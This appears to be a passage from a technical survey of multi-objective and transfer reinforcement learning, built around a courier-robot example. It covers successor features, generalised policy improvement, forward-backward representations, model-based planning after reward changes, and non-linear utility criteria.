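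Suppose the courier robot has stored only policy A, with the value vector (10, 0), and policy D, with (0, 10), and the operator now wants equal weights. Each scores 5.0, while policy B, with (7, 6), would score 6.5. Whether the robot can reach 6.5 by switching between A and D depends on how B obtains its rewards.

Suppose first that the morning route is dense with customers and the afternoon route is hilly. Driving fast earns 7 parcels in the morning and 3 in the afternoon. Driving slowly saves 4 units of battery in the morning and 6 in the afternoon. The robot chooses a speed twice, and for each choice it computes the score for the rest of the shift.

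| Choice | Score if it then follows A | Score if it then follows D |
|---|---|---|
| Morning, fast | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Morning, slow | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Afternoon, fast | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Afternoon, slow | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The robot drives fast in the morning and slowly in the afternoon, and ends the day with (7, 6). This is exactly how B behaves, although the robot never stored B. With only A and D in memory, it finds the best policy for every w. It drives slowly all day when w is below 4/11, fast all day when w is above 2/3, and like B in between.

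Now suppose there are ten streets instead, and on each the robot either delivers one parcel or saves one unit of battery. At equal weights, every mixture of fast and slow driving scores 5.0. B scores higher by taking a canal path, which helps only if the robot stays on it to the end. A and D both turn back at the first junction, and the detour loses them one street's reward. Turning onto the path and then following A earns (9, 0), and following D earns (0, 9). Both score 4.5, which is less than 5.0, so the robot stays on the streets and scores 1.5 points less than B.

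Generalised policy improvement evaluates each possible next action by assuming that the agent will follow one of its stored policies afterwards. It can combine these policies if each step towards a better route looks worthwhile when followed by at least one of them. It cannot find a route that needs several unfamiliar actions in a row before any of them brings a benefit. To find such a route, the agent has to learn another policy or plan with a model.

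### How far the shortfall can go

Barreto and colleagues also compare the combined policy with the best possible one for the new weights. If the stored policies are optimal for weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the shortfall is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φmax × the distance from w to the nearest stored wⱼ + ε)

where φmax is the greatest length of a feature vector in any one step. The reasoning is that similar weights give similar rewards, so a policy that is optimal for one reward cannot be very bad for the other.

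This bound is often too loose to be useful. Suppose a courier that drives without end delivers one parcel or saves one unit of battery at every step, and γ = 0.9. At equal weights it scores 5 in total. With only A and D stored, the nearest trained weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both at a distance of 0.71, so the bound allows a shortfall of 14. The bound falls below 5 only if the courier has trained with a weight on parcels between about 0.32 and 0.68. A fine enough grid of trained weights guarantees good performance for all weights, but the number of policies it needs grows rapidly with the number of features.

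*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) extends the guarantees to rewards that are not exactly linear in the features. If the linear formula differs from the true reward by at most δ in each step, its estimate of any policy's return is off by at most δ/(1 − γ). The combined policy's return can then be lower than that of the best stored policy by up to twice that amount, which is 1 point for δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9.

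All of this assumes that the dynamics stay the same. Successor features describe where a policy leads, so closing a bridge makes them wrong, just as it does value vectors. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, derive a bound that also includes the mismatch between the old and new transition probabilities. The bound reduces to the earlier guarantees when the dynamics are unchanged. They tested their method on a grid world, assuming that the transition probabilities are linear in known features.

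### Navigation and a robot arm

Barreto and colleagues tested the approach in a simulation with four rooms, where an agent picks up objects on its way to a goal in the farthest room. The 12 objects belonged to three classes. Every 20,000 steps, the experimenters drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class, so an object worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. Over 250 tasks, the agent's average return was more than double that of a method that reuses old policies at random, and that method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

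The agent received a signal whenever the task changed and kept learning within each task, so the averages reflect the benefits of both a good start and further training. A version that learned features from the first 20 tasks reached good performance sooner than one with features that predicted the rewards exactly. Barreto and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned features were nonzero almost everywhere, while the exact ones were zero except at objects and the goal.

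In the second experiment, each task was to move a simulated two-joint arm to one of 12 targets, and the agent trained on only four of them. As it learned those four tasks, it also got better at the other eight. But the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the agent had collected information about the eight test targets from the start. The improvement is good evidence for transfer to new weights, but it doesn't show transfer to features the agent had not been recording.

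### An optimal policy for every linear reward

Barreto and colleagues left open which policies an agent should store. To decide this, Alegre and colleagues use optimistic linear support to choose the weights for training. Their algorithm, SFOLS, also stores the successor features of every policy it learns. Once the stored policies form a convex coverage set, generalised policy improvement over them is optimal for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features.

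The proof is that a convex coverage set already contains an optimal policy for any such weights, and generalised policy improvement never does worse than the best stored policy. So once the set is complete, the robot could do just as well by following a single stored policy for the whole shift. Recombination matters while the set is incomplete, as in the example with the morning and afternoon routes, where it lets the robot do with two stored policies what would otherwise take three.

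The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- the reward is linear in features that the agent observes at every step;
- the agent knows the new weights, and the dynamics have not changed;
- the learning algorithm finds an optimal policy for each weight vector it trains on, or one within a known ε of optimal, in which case the final guarantee has the same error.

Alegre and colleagues also consider only non-negative weights that add up to 1. They say this loses no generality because rescaling a reward doesn't change the best policy. But rescaling by a positive constant doesn't change a weight's sign, so a designer who expects negative weights on a feature has to include the negative of that feature as an extra feature.

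In Deep Sea Treasure, generalised policy improvement recovered the whole convex coverage set from the first three policies SFOLS stored. In a version of the four-room task, a competing method that always trains for the worst-case reward led for the first five rounds and then stopped improving, while SFOLS kept improving. On a simulated arm with four targets and neural networks, SFOLS solved the task after five rounds. The other methods needed about three times as many further rounds to come close, and never reached its performance. Recombining policies also beat following the best single policy until the fifth round, as the theory suggests it should when the set is incomplete.

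The last experiment was closest to a courier whose operator keeps changing the weights. After 15 rounds of preparation, the experimenters drew new weights every 10,000 steps. SFOLS always earned at least as much as the other methods, while an ordinary deep Q-learning agent struggled to relearn after each change. The comparison shows the value of preparation, but the scores exclude the steps SFOLS spent on it.

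### One network for many successor features

Storing a separate ψ for each policy has the same memory problem as storing separate Q-tables. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) uses one network for all policies, ψ(s, a, z), whose extra input z describes a policy, for example by the reward weights it is best for.

An ordinary conditioned network takes w as its only preference input, so it produces only the values of the policy for w. With universal successor features, the robot can score the policy for w = 0.8, and a handful of others, at the new weight of 0.5 before choosing an action. Envelope Q-learning makes a similar search during training, but here the agent makes it when it acts. Borsa and colleagues intend the method to interpolate where the network is reliable and fall back on known policies elsewhere. The guarantee of generalised policy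 improvement still includes the penalty for errors, which are hard to measure in a network.

*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that successor features need features defined in advance, which may leave out important aspects of the environment, and that they don't directly yield an optimal policy for an arbitrary new reward. SFOLS overcomes the second limitation for linear rewards, but not the first.

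### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, try to do without a list of features. They start from M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of visits that a policy π will make to state s′ after taking action a in state s. For any reward that is a function of the state, multiplying M(s, a, s′) by the reward in s′ and summing over all s′ gives the Q-value of π for action a in state s.

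Storing these numbers for every pair of states and every policy is impossible in a large environment. Touati and Ollivier approximate each one by a product of two learned vectors with d entries:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′)

The forward vector F summarises where the agent will go if it follows the policy labelled z, and the backward vector B summarises how one gets to s′. The factor ρ(s′) is the share of s′ in the training data. The method has three stages:

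1. The agent trains F and B without any rewards. It draws random labels z and adjusts the vectors until their products satisfy the Bellman equation for visits.
2. When a reward function r arrives, the agent computes z as the average of r(s)B(s) over the states in its data. If the task is to reach one particular state, z is just the B vector of that state.
3. In each state, it takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z.

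If the factorisation is exact, the resulting policy is optimal. Summing the visits times the rewards gives F(s, a, z)·z, which is therefore the true Q-value of the policy labelled z for the new reward. In every state, that policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, and any policy that does this with its own Q-values is optimal.

The label z describes both the reward and the policy. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a simpler version, with unrelated labels for the two, might need a computationally heavy search for the best policy at test time. Sharing the label makes the definition circular, because F and the policies depend on each other. Training therefore has to find an F and a set of policies that are mutually consistent.

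#### What a finite dimension loses

An exact factorisation exists in a finite environment if d is larger than the number of state-action pairs, but in a large environment that is too many dimensions to be useful. With fewer dimensions, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards that are linear combinations of the d entries of B. The method resembles successor features in this respect, except that the agent finds the features itself.

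A few features can still cover many tasks. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) gives the example of a ring of n places, where an agent can step left or right. Two features, the cosine and sine of the agent's angle on the ring, are enough to produce an optimal policy for reaching any place, however large n is.

The same two features fail on other rewards. Suppose a courier on a ring of 12 stops can collect a reward at either of two opposite stops. The vectors for those stops point in opposite directions and sum to zero, so the courier computes z = 0 and gives every action the same score. The same happens if the rewards alternate between +1 and −1 from stop to stop. More generally, Touati and Ollivier state that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero.

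A small d is expected to preserve long-range behaviour but blur local detail. In a maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. With d = 75, the blurring was much weaker. In theory, if the error in the factorisation averages ε, the policy's shortfall is at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. For γ = 0.99, this bound is 300ε times the largest reward.

Touati and Ollivier trained agents to reach goals in two mazes, with a robot arm, and in Ms. Pac-Man, which had 148 possible goal positions. Success rose with the representation dimension d, and the best setting matched methods trained specifically to reach goals. The same agents could also go to the nearer of two goals or avoid forbidden places specified only after training, though the evidence for these tasks consists of example trajectories.

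In Ms. Pac-Man, B received only the player's position on the screen. This made the problem much easier and still allowed any reward that depends only on position, including non-linear ones. It ruled out rewards that depend on anything else, such as the time of day.

### Tests of zero-shot reinforcement learning

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier define a zero-shot agent as one that learns about its environment without rewards and can then produce a good policy for any reward function without more learning or planning. They compared forward-backward representations with ten kinds of successor features on 13 tasks, which involved reaching goals in a maze or making simulated bodies walk, run, jump or flip. Each agent learned from one of three fixed datasets, each collected by an exploration algorithm. The researchers repeated every combination with ten random seeds.

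The experiments compared each method with an ordinary offline learner that trained on the same dataset with the task's rewards included. Forward-backward representations reached 81% of that learner's performance on average, and 85% on the best dataset. The next best method, at 74%, used successor features that vary slowly as the agent moves through the environment, like the cosine and sine on the ring. No other method performed well across all tasks and datasets.

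In the maze, performance depended heavily on the choice of features. Successor features built on the agent's coordinates (x, y) failed, even though those coordinates give its exact position, because a weighted sum of x and y can reward going further north or east but not stopping at a particular point. On the four-legged robot, even random features did well.

The percentages also hide the effect of poor data. On one dataset, the baseline for these percentages performed very badly on every task with the four-legged robot, so a high percentage there would mean little. Touati and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind can handle tasks too different from the behaviour in its data. They also note that their experiments were small and all the environments deterministic.

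Later tests vary the data. *TD-JEPA* (2025) uses four domains whose datasets cover the environment well and nine whose datasets cover it poorly, with both sensor readings and camera images as input. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats its tests on random samples of 100,000 transitions to imitate limited, low-quality data.

Averages over tasks can hide complete failures. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports eight sets of scores for a maze with one goal in each corner. All eight scores for the top left corner were between 557 and 943, and all eight for the bottom right were 0. For the bottom left, six were 0 and the other two were 139 and 799. When every score for a corner is 0, the cause is probably the data or the maze, not one faulty method.

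*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a simpler algorithm that avoids the circular definition. It learns forward and backward vectors only for the policy that collected the data, taking each next action from the dataset as SARSA does, and then uses those vectors to derive policies for new rewards. This should make training more stable, but it performs only one round of improvement on the logged behaviour. If the log came from a robot that followed A, the courier would again miss the canal path.

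Such methods are harder to compare because the published settings can differ from the released code. When *SUAF* (2026) reproduced the simpler algorithm, it followed the released code, which used a backward network with three layers of width 256 and a normalisation step. The algorithm's paper listed two layers of width 512 and no normalisation.

Its test protocol also gives the "zero-shot" agent a lot of information about the new reward. The agent infers each task from 100,000 transitions labelled with rewards, ten times as many as Touati and colleagues used for most of their tasks. If the operator can write the new reward as a formula, they can produce these with little effort by relabelling old logs. If the reward depends on customers' ratings, the courier would have to make many deliveries before it could work out what its customers want.

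## Keeping a model of the environment when the reward changes

A courier robot that stores only policies A and D never takes the canal path, because it assumes it will follow one of them after its next step, and both turn back at the path's first junction. A robot with a dynamics model can work out what the path is worth if it makes the best choice at every junction.

### Dynamics and reward as separate terms

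For the best policy, the Bellman equation is

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q*(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. When the operator changes the weights, the reward r changes and the transition function T stays the same. Q* depends on both, so every stored Q-value has the old reward built into it.

The canal example shows the difference. Ignoring discounting, these are the values of the robot's first move at the two weights:

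| First move | Best value at w = 0.8 | Best value at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the streets | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Turn onto the canal path | 7.2 | 6.5 |

After the change, a robot that stored the first column has two wrong numbers, which rank the moves in the wrong order, but its knowledge of the map is still correct. Turning onto the path leads to a junction where the robot can go on, which is worth 6.5 with the new weights, or turn back, which is worth 4.5. The planner works backwards from the end of the shift, so it gives the junction the higher value, 6.5, whereas generalised policy improvement over A and D had to use 4.5. The planner therefore prefers the path to the streets.

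Stored value vectors remain correct too, but nothing in those of A and D reveals that B exists.

### New experience and new computation

With a model, the robot needs no new experience when the reward changes, but it still has to compute a new policy. Choosing the best of 11 stored policies takes 22 multiplications when there are two objectives. Planning by value iteration takes far more, because it applies the Bellman equation to every state repeatedly until the values settle. With 10,000 places, four actions and five possible next states for each action, one sweep through the states takes 200,000 multiplications. At γ = 0.99, the robot needs 459 sweeps to shrink its initial error a hundredfold, or about 92 million multiplications. A processor that does a billion per second finishes in about a tenth of a second, which is too short a delay for an operator to notice.

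But the delay grows with the number of states. If the state also records the battery's charge as one of 100 levels and which of 20 parcels the robot has delivered, there are about 100 million times as many states, and the same calculation takes more than three months.

Agents for large problems therefore usually search only from the state they are in. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced the best-known example, MuZero, which learns a model of a game without being given the rules. In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues ran MuZero with 50 simulations before every move, whereas a conditioned network needs one evaluation. Searching this way spreads the planning over the whole run, so the agent starts acting on the new reward sooner but takes longer over each action.

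The robot can also combine the two approaches by following its best stored policy until the planner finishes. On the canal map it would score 5.0 per shift in the meantime and 6.5 afterwards.

### Exploring before there is a reward

To plan for any reward, the robot needs a model that is accurate wherever a future reward might send it. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much experience this takes. Their agent first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and has to compute a good policy without any further experience. The method has four steps:

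1. For each state and each time step, the agent sets itself a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise. It runs an existing learning algorithm on this reward and keeps the policies it produces.
2. It repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it for an episode and records what happens.
3. It estimates the transition probabilities from the records.
4. When a reward function arrives, it plans with the estimated probabilities.

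The agent can neglect states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, since they hardly affect any policy's return. For all other states, Jin and colleagues prove that the records contain enough visits. With probability at least 1 − p, the agent can then find a policy within ε of the best for every reward function, after at most this many episodes of exploration:

c × [H⁵S²Aι/ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³/ε]

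- S is the number of states and A the number of actions.
- H is the number of steps in an episode.
- ε is the permitted shortfall in return, when the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1.
- p is the permitted probability of failure.
- ι is log(SAH/(pε)), which grows slowly.
- c is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem.

Jin and colleagues also prove that on some problems, any algorithm needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes. An agent that knows the reward in advance needs on the order of SAH²/ε², which is fewer by a factor of S. With a known reward, the agent only has to learn how good the next state will be on average. Otherwise, it has to learn the probability of each next state, because a later reward may single out any of them.

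For a courier robot with 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per shift and a permitted shortfall of 1, these orders of magnitude are 40,000 shifts when the reward is known and 4 million when it isn't. Exploring for every reward at once therefore saves shifts only if the robot would otherwise learn more than about 100 rewards from scratch. Relabelling old experience would raise that number.

The upper bound is much larger than 4 million. Leaving out c and ι, its first term is 4 billion shifts and its second is 4 × 10¹⁵. Jin and colleagues treat the second term as lower-order, but in this example it is smaller than the first only if ε is below about a millionth. The theorem shows how the amount of experience needed grows, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how long to explore.

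Doubling the number of states quadruples the number of episodes, which is a problem for large state spaces. A courier that tracks whether each of 20 parcels has been delivered must distinguish over a million combinations, so S² exceeds a trillion. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites a bound that does not depend on S, but it applies only to a special class of problems. The bound is of order d³H⁶ log(1/δ)/ε², where d is the number of features that describe a state and action and δ is the probability of failure. To use it, the designer must know features in which the transition probabilities are linear, which is rarely possible for a robot that sees through a camera.

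Jin and colleagues count the episodes used for exploration but don't account for the service lost during them. A delivery company would have to accept many shifts in which the robot drives to remote corners only to see what is there.

### Using a model to prepare a set of policies

A model can also help an agent build a coverage set faster. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) uses generalised policy improvement to choose which weights to train on and which transitions to learn from.

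Like optimistic linear support, their method only considers weights at which the lines of two stored policies cross. But it ranks these crossings by the guaranteed improvement, which is the score of the combined policy minus the score of the best single stored policy. Optimistic linear support ranks them by the most a new policy could add.

With A and D stored, the courier has a crossing at w = 0.5, where each policy scores 5.0. If the robot can combine fast mornings with slow afternoons, the combined policy scores 6.5, so the sure improvement is 1.5. On the canal map, the sure improvement is 0, although learning B would also add 1.5. The ranking can therefore put a valuable crossing last. The method still finds B because it trains at every crossing before stopping.

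The agent chooses which transitions to train on by comparing its current estimate of a step's value with what the step would be worth if the agent then followed the best stored policy. Suppose the courier has equal weights and γ = 0.9, and delivers a parcel worth 0.5. The next junction has an estimated value of 2.0 under its policy for equal weights and 3.0 under its battery-saving policy. The current estimate for the delivery step is 2.3. Ordinary prioritised replay favours transitions with large errors, but the error here is zero, since 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.3. The new rule gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.2, so the transition has a priority of 3.2 − 2.3 = 0.9 and the agent trains on it early.

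The model is a group of neural networks that predict the next state and the whole reward vector. After each real step, the agent picks high-priority states from its replay buffer, simulates a step from each, and trains a conditioned network on both real and simulated steps. Methods that learn from simulated steps are called Dyna methods. Because the model predicts the whole vector, the agent can use every simulated step to learn for any weights.

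Alegre and colleagues compared the method with envelope Q-learning and with SFOLS, their earlier algorithm. In Deep Sea Treasure, each method had 4,000 steps per round. This was too few for SFOLS, which stored policies that were still poor and then used them to choose its next weights. The new method's largest regret soon fell to nearly zero there and in Minecart. On a simulated one-legged robot that trades speed against jumping height, it had a higher expected utility than an evolutionary method allowed ten times as many interactions with the environment.

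The results are stronger evidence for the choice of weights than for the model. On the one-legged robot, the method also outperformed its competitor without the model. Part of this advantage may come from the underlying algorithm, which reuses old experience, unlike the competitor's PPO. In Deep Sea Treasure, adding the model and the choice of transitions brought larger improvements per round. All three tests used weighted sums of known objectives, so they show that a model can help to prepare a set of policies, but not how well the agent could plan for another kind of reward.

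### Training one policy inside a frozen model

Weber, Swazinna and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data*, do all their training inside a model of the environment. Their method is meant for operators such as those of a gas turbine, who want maximum power when demand is high and less wear or lower emissions at other times. Experimenting on a running turbine is expensive, so the agent has to learn from logged data.

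The log contains states and actions but no rewards. The user writes the reward as a formula with adjustable parameters, called objectives, such as a target position or the weight on wear. Weber and colleagues train a group of networks as a model that predicts the next state, then freeze it. They simulate many runs in this model, each with randomly drawn objectives, to train a policy network that takes the objectives as input. They call this a variable objective policy. The model can stay frozen because its predictions don't depend on the objectives. A value function would depend on them, so the agent would have to train it together with the policy, which may make learning unstable.

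In the main experiment, a cart must swing up a pole and balance it at a chosen position. The log held 1,000 episodes of random actions, with up to 250 steps each. The objectives were the target position and the weight on keeping the pole upright. The table compares the policy with separate policies learned for each pair of objectives by CQL, a model-free offline method. Scores are sums of penalties, so values closer to zero are better.

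| Target position, weight on upright pole | Variable policy, predicted by the model | Variable policy, real score | Separate CQL policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 m, 0 | −34 | −44 | −57 |
| −1 m, 3 | −162 | −166 | −226 |
| 0 m, 1 | −74 | −74 | −523 |
| 1 m, 2 | −123 | −121 | −175 |

CQL differs from the new method in many ways besides its fixed objectives, so its scores are of little use for measuring any performance lost to flexibility. For a better comparison, Weber and colleagues used their own method to train separate policies, each for one pair of objectives. The variable policy did about as well as these.

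They also moved the target from −1 m to +1 m in the middle of a run. With a weight of 3 on the pole, the policy kept it nearly upright and moved the cart slowly. With a weight of 1, it let the pole swing through and reached the target sooner. On a simulated industrial plant with random noise and delays, the policy scored −195 under the standard objectives, matching methods trained only for those objectives.

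Random actions from random starting points cover a small system like the cart well, but the log of a real turbine would cover less because it would come mostly from a cautious controller. Errors also add up over simulated steps. The cart policy trained well on simulated runs of 65 steps and worse on runs longer than 80. The method also needs a reward whose slope indicates how to improve the policy, so a strict requirement such as "at least 7 units of battery" would have to be smoothed first.

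At run time, a variable objective policy works like any other conditioned network, with no planning delay. Its advantage is that if the user wants a reward outside the trained range, the designers can train a new policy in the same frozen model. This takes computing time but no new data, provided that the log covers the states the new policy will visit.

### Models that predict only reward and value

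The models described so far predict the next state. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MuZero instead trains its model to predict rewards, values and improved policies, not to reconstruct what the agent observes.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) gives a theoretical reason for such models. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same Bellman updates for every policy and value function in those sets. An agent with limited memory can then use a simpler, value-equivalent model without planning any worse. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that such a model can ignore aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

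That is an advantage only while the task stays the same. Suppose the courier learns a value-equivalent model at w = 1, when only parcels count. Two streets bring one parcel each and lead to places with equally many parcels ahead, but one climbs a hill and uses three more units of battery. The model can represent the streets as identical and all its predictions will still be correct. If the operator then lowers w to 0.5, the flat street is better by 1.5 points, but the courier cannot discover this by planning with the model.

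A network might keep the information by accident, but nothing in its training requires it to. The designer can require it by training the model on the values of all objectives under many policies. With more objectives and policies, fewer simplifications are possible, so the model has to resemble the real environment more closely. It may still leave out information that a new objective, such as noise, depends on.

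MuZero's model also has trouble when the reward doesn't change. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the model generally could not evaluate policies accurately, especially those that differed most from the policy that had collected its data. MuZero's search still works partly because a learned policy steers it towards actions for which the model is more accurate. After the reward changes, the good actions may be the ones that policy steers the search away from.

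### Latent learning and revaluation in animals and people

Psychologists have long tested whether animals can use knowledge they acquired without a reward. In experiments on latent learning, rats explored a maze for days without finding food. Once food appeared, they soon ran to it about as efficiently as rats that had found food there from the start. In revaluation experiments, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and experimenters then make that food unattractive away from the lever, for example by pairing it with illness. Many rats then press less, although they have never experienced a bad result from pressing. Rats with very long training often keep pressing. Researchers test people with tasks that involve two successive choices. Someone who has a model of how the first choice leads to the second responds differently to an unexpected reward than someone without one. Van Seijen and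 colleagues describe a well-established hypothesis that the human brain has both a habitual system, which credits actions that led to reward, and a deliberative one, which considers what each action would lead to. They also warn that different internal processes can produce similar behaviour. For instance, an agent with stored successor features would also stop pressing the lever as soon as it learned the food's new value, without planning.

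### Do model-based agents adapt to a local change?

Van Seijen and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a test for learning algorithms. The environment has two end points. Reaching the first earns 4 and reaching the second earns 2, so from most places the agent should head for the first. After the agent has learned this, the reward at the first end point drops to 1. The agent then trains while confined to a small zone around that point. Finally, the experimenters start it midway between the two end points. An agent that plans with a good model goes to the second end point immediately, although it hasn't been there since the change.

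Regret here is the number of training steps, with each step weighted by how often the agent still fails at that stage. On a small grid, an agent with a table-based model and full planning had a regret of 0, even when irrelevant details slowed its earlier learning. Sarsa(λ), a model-free method, had a regret of 14,920 steps, and Q-learning had 39,520.

Having a model wasn't enough. An agent that predicted one step ahead had a regret of 1,680, but regret was 24,870 for an agent that predicted two steps ahead and 34,770 for one that predicted five. A prediction several steps ahead depends on what the agent does in between, and these models had learned where the agent would end up if it kept behaving as it did under the old reward.

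The test of MuZero used a version of Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to get up a hill. MuZero's regret was 2,240 steps at its best setting and 6,120 at its worst, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). Doubling the number of simulated searches to 100 made no substantial difference, so too little search was probably not the cause of its regret.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test to a pass or fail and applied it to PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn models from camera images. Both had to move a simulated arm to one of two targets, and both failed. Wan and colleagues found four causes of failure across the agents they studied:

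- The agent updates values only for states it is currently visiting, so the news never reaches the rest of the map. They suspect that this is part of MuZero's problem.
- The model's predictions assume the old policy, as in the two-step model.
- A large replay buffer is full of old rewards, which distort what the model learns about the new one.
- With a small buffer, a neural network forgets the places the agent hasn't visited lately.

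DreamerV2 has no good size for its replay buffer when the reward changes. When it kept all its old data, it overestimated the reward that had dropped. When the experimenters cleared the buffer, it estimated that reward correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else. A Dyna method with a linear model passed a similar test on Mountain Car, but its neural version did not.

Changing which transitions the replay buffer discards can solve this, as Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) show in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. When a new transition arrives and its neighbourhood is full, their buffer drops the oldest transition in that neighbourhood. This removes the old rewards near the first end point but keeps the data about distant places. With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural Dyna method all came close to the best possible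 return after the change. On Mountain Car, it held about 30,000 transitions, while the ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and failed. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report that the same three kinds of agent also adapt if they use separate models for different parts of the environment.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, in environments that are easy to explore. Reaching a target with the arm took about 25 actions on average, and they caution that longer tasks may also need better planning.

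All these tests are harder than the courier's situation in one respect, because nobody tells the agent that the reward has changed or what the new one is. When an operator announces w = 0.5, the robot can relabel every stored transition, so no old rewards remain in its data. The other three causes of failure still apply. Even with the right formula for the new reward, the robot can plan badly because its network has forgotten the canal path or its model assumes that the robot always drives fast.

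### World models trained without rewards

Recent work often trains the model without any reward, so training doesn't favor discarding information that the present task doesn't need. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared planning in such a model with model-free methods, including zero-shot ones, on logs without rewards. The model is latent, meaning it predicts a compact summary of the next observation rather than the observation itself. Model-free methods did best when good data was abundant. Planning did better in new layouts, with little data, and when the agent had to join pieces of different recorded runs. The conditions that favored planning are more relevant to a courier whose old logs come from a robot that always drove fast.

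*Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) learns a model of the environment from camera images and actions, and the user supplies an image of the desired outcome only after training. The planner predicts a summary of the outcome of each candidate sequence of actions, then scores the sequence by how close that summary is to the summary of the goal image. A goal image works for a task like moving an object to a given place, but it can't express a change in a trade-off, such as a parcel now being worth as much as a unit of battery. To plan for that change, the agent would also need a way to read the parcel count and battery level from the summary.

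A model that predicts well may still be a poor basis for planning. Both *ATM* (2026) and *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) address this problem. One possible reason for it is that the distance between summaries need not match distance in the world. Photographs taken from opposite banks of a canal can look almost the same even though the nearest bridge is ten minutes away, so a planner that minimises the difference between them may leave the courier on the wrong bank.

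## Non-linear utilities and changes nobody prepared for

Most of the methods so far assume that the utility function is a weighted sum. The courier's operator who requires at least 7 units of battery has a non-linear one:

u(parcels, battery) = parcels if battery ≥ 7, and 0 otherwise

Before the robot can look for the best policy, the operator has to decide whether the condition applies to every shift or only to the average across shifts.

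### Two ways to apply a utility function

The scalarised expected returns (SER) criterion, u(E[G]), applies the utility function u to the average of the return vectors G, while the expected scalarised returns (ESR) criterion, E[u(G)], applies u to each run's return vector before averaging.

Suppose each of the courier's policies yields exactly its value vector on every shift. C is then the best single policy under both criteria, with 4 parcels. The criteria give different results when the courier switches between policies at random.

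| Plan | Average return | Utility of expected returns | Expected utility of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| C on every shift | (4, 7) | 4 | 4 |
| B on 75% of shifts, D on the rest | (5.25, 7) | 5.25 | 0 |
| A on half of the shifts, C on the rest | (7, 3.5) | 0 | 2 |

The mixture of B and D therefore beats C only under the first criterion. The last row shows that the second criterion can also give the higher score.

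Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a daily commute. If an employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so only the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter needs a plan that works each day.

Some users care about both individual outcomes and their total over time. Mertens and colleagues construct a problem in which three employees share three tasks with toxic substances. An employee's dose is the task's toxicity times one minus the employee's skill, plus noise. Utility falls steeply above about 25 units a day and 400 a month. If everyone keeps their own task, the most skilled employee absorbs about 17.5 units a day, which is below the daily threshold but adds up to 525 over 30 days, above the monthly one.

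An agent that considered only daily doses kept the employees at their own tasks. When it used the expected utility of each month's doses, it rotated them so that everyone's monthly dose stayed near 400, though daily doses sometimes exceeded the limit. When it used the utility of the average month, it protected two employees and gave the least experienced one far too high a dose. Mertens and colleagues then multiplied the daily, monthly and long-run utilities, and the resulting policy exposed that employee even more. They conclude that agents should consider all timescales at once. The experiment shows that the criteria lead to different schedules, but combining them didn't protect everyone. Each utility is a sum over the employees, so high scores for two can make up for a low score for the third.

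### Why the Bellman equation fails

The Bellman equation lets an agent compare possible futures without considering what it has already earned. This works when utility is a weighted sum of rewards, because past rewards add the same amount to every option. With a non-linear utility function, past rewards can add different amounts to different options, because u(past + future) generally differs from u(past) + u(future).

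*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example in which utility is the product of two returns. An agent can finish its run by earning a further (1, 1) or (10, 0). Taken alone, the first is worth 1 and the second 0. But if the agent has already earned (0, 10), the first brings its total to (1, 11), worth 11, and the second to (10, 10), worth 100.

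The usual repair is to add the running total of past rewards to the state. If R is this total and t is the number of steps left, the best expected utility satisfies a new recursion, shown here without discounting:

V(s, R, 0) = u(R)

V(s, R, t) = the highest value, over all actions a, of Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′, R + r(s, a), t − 1)

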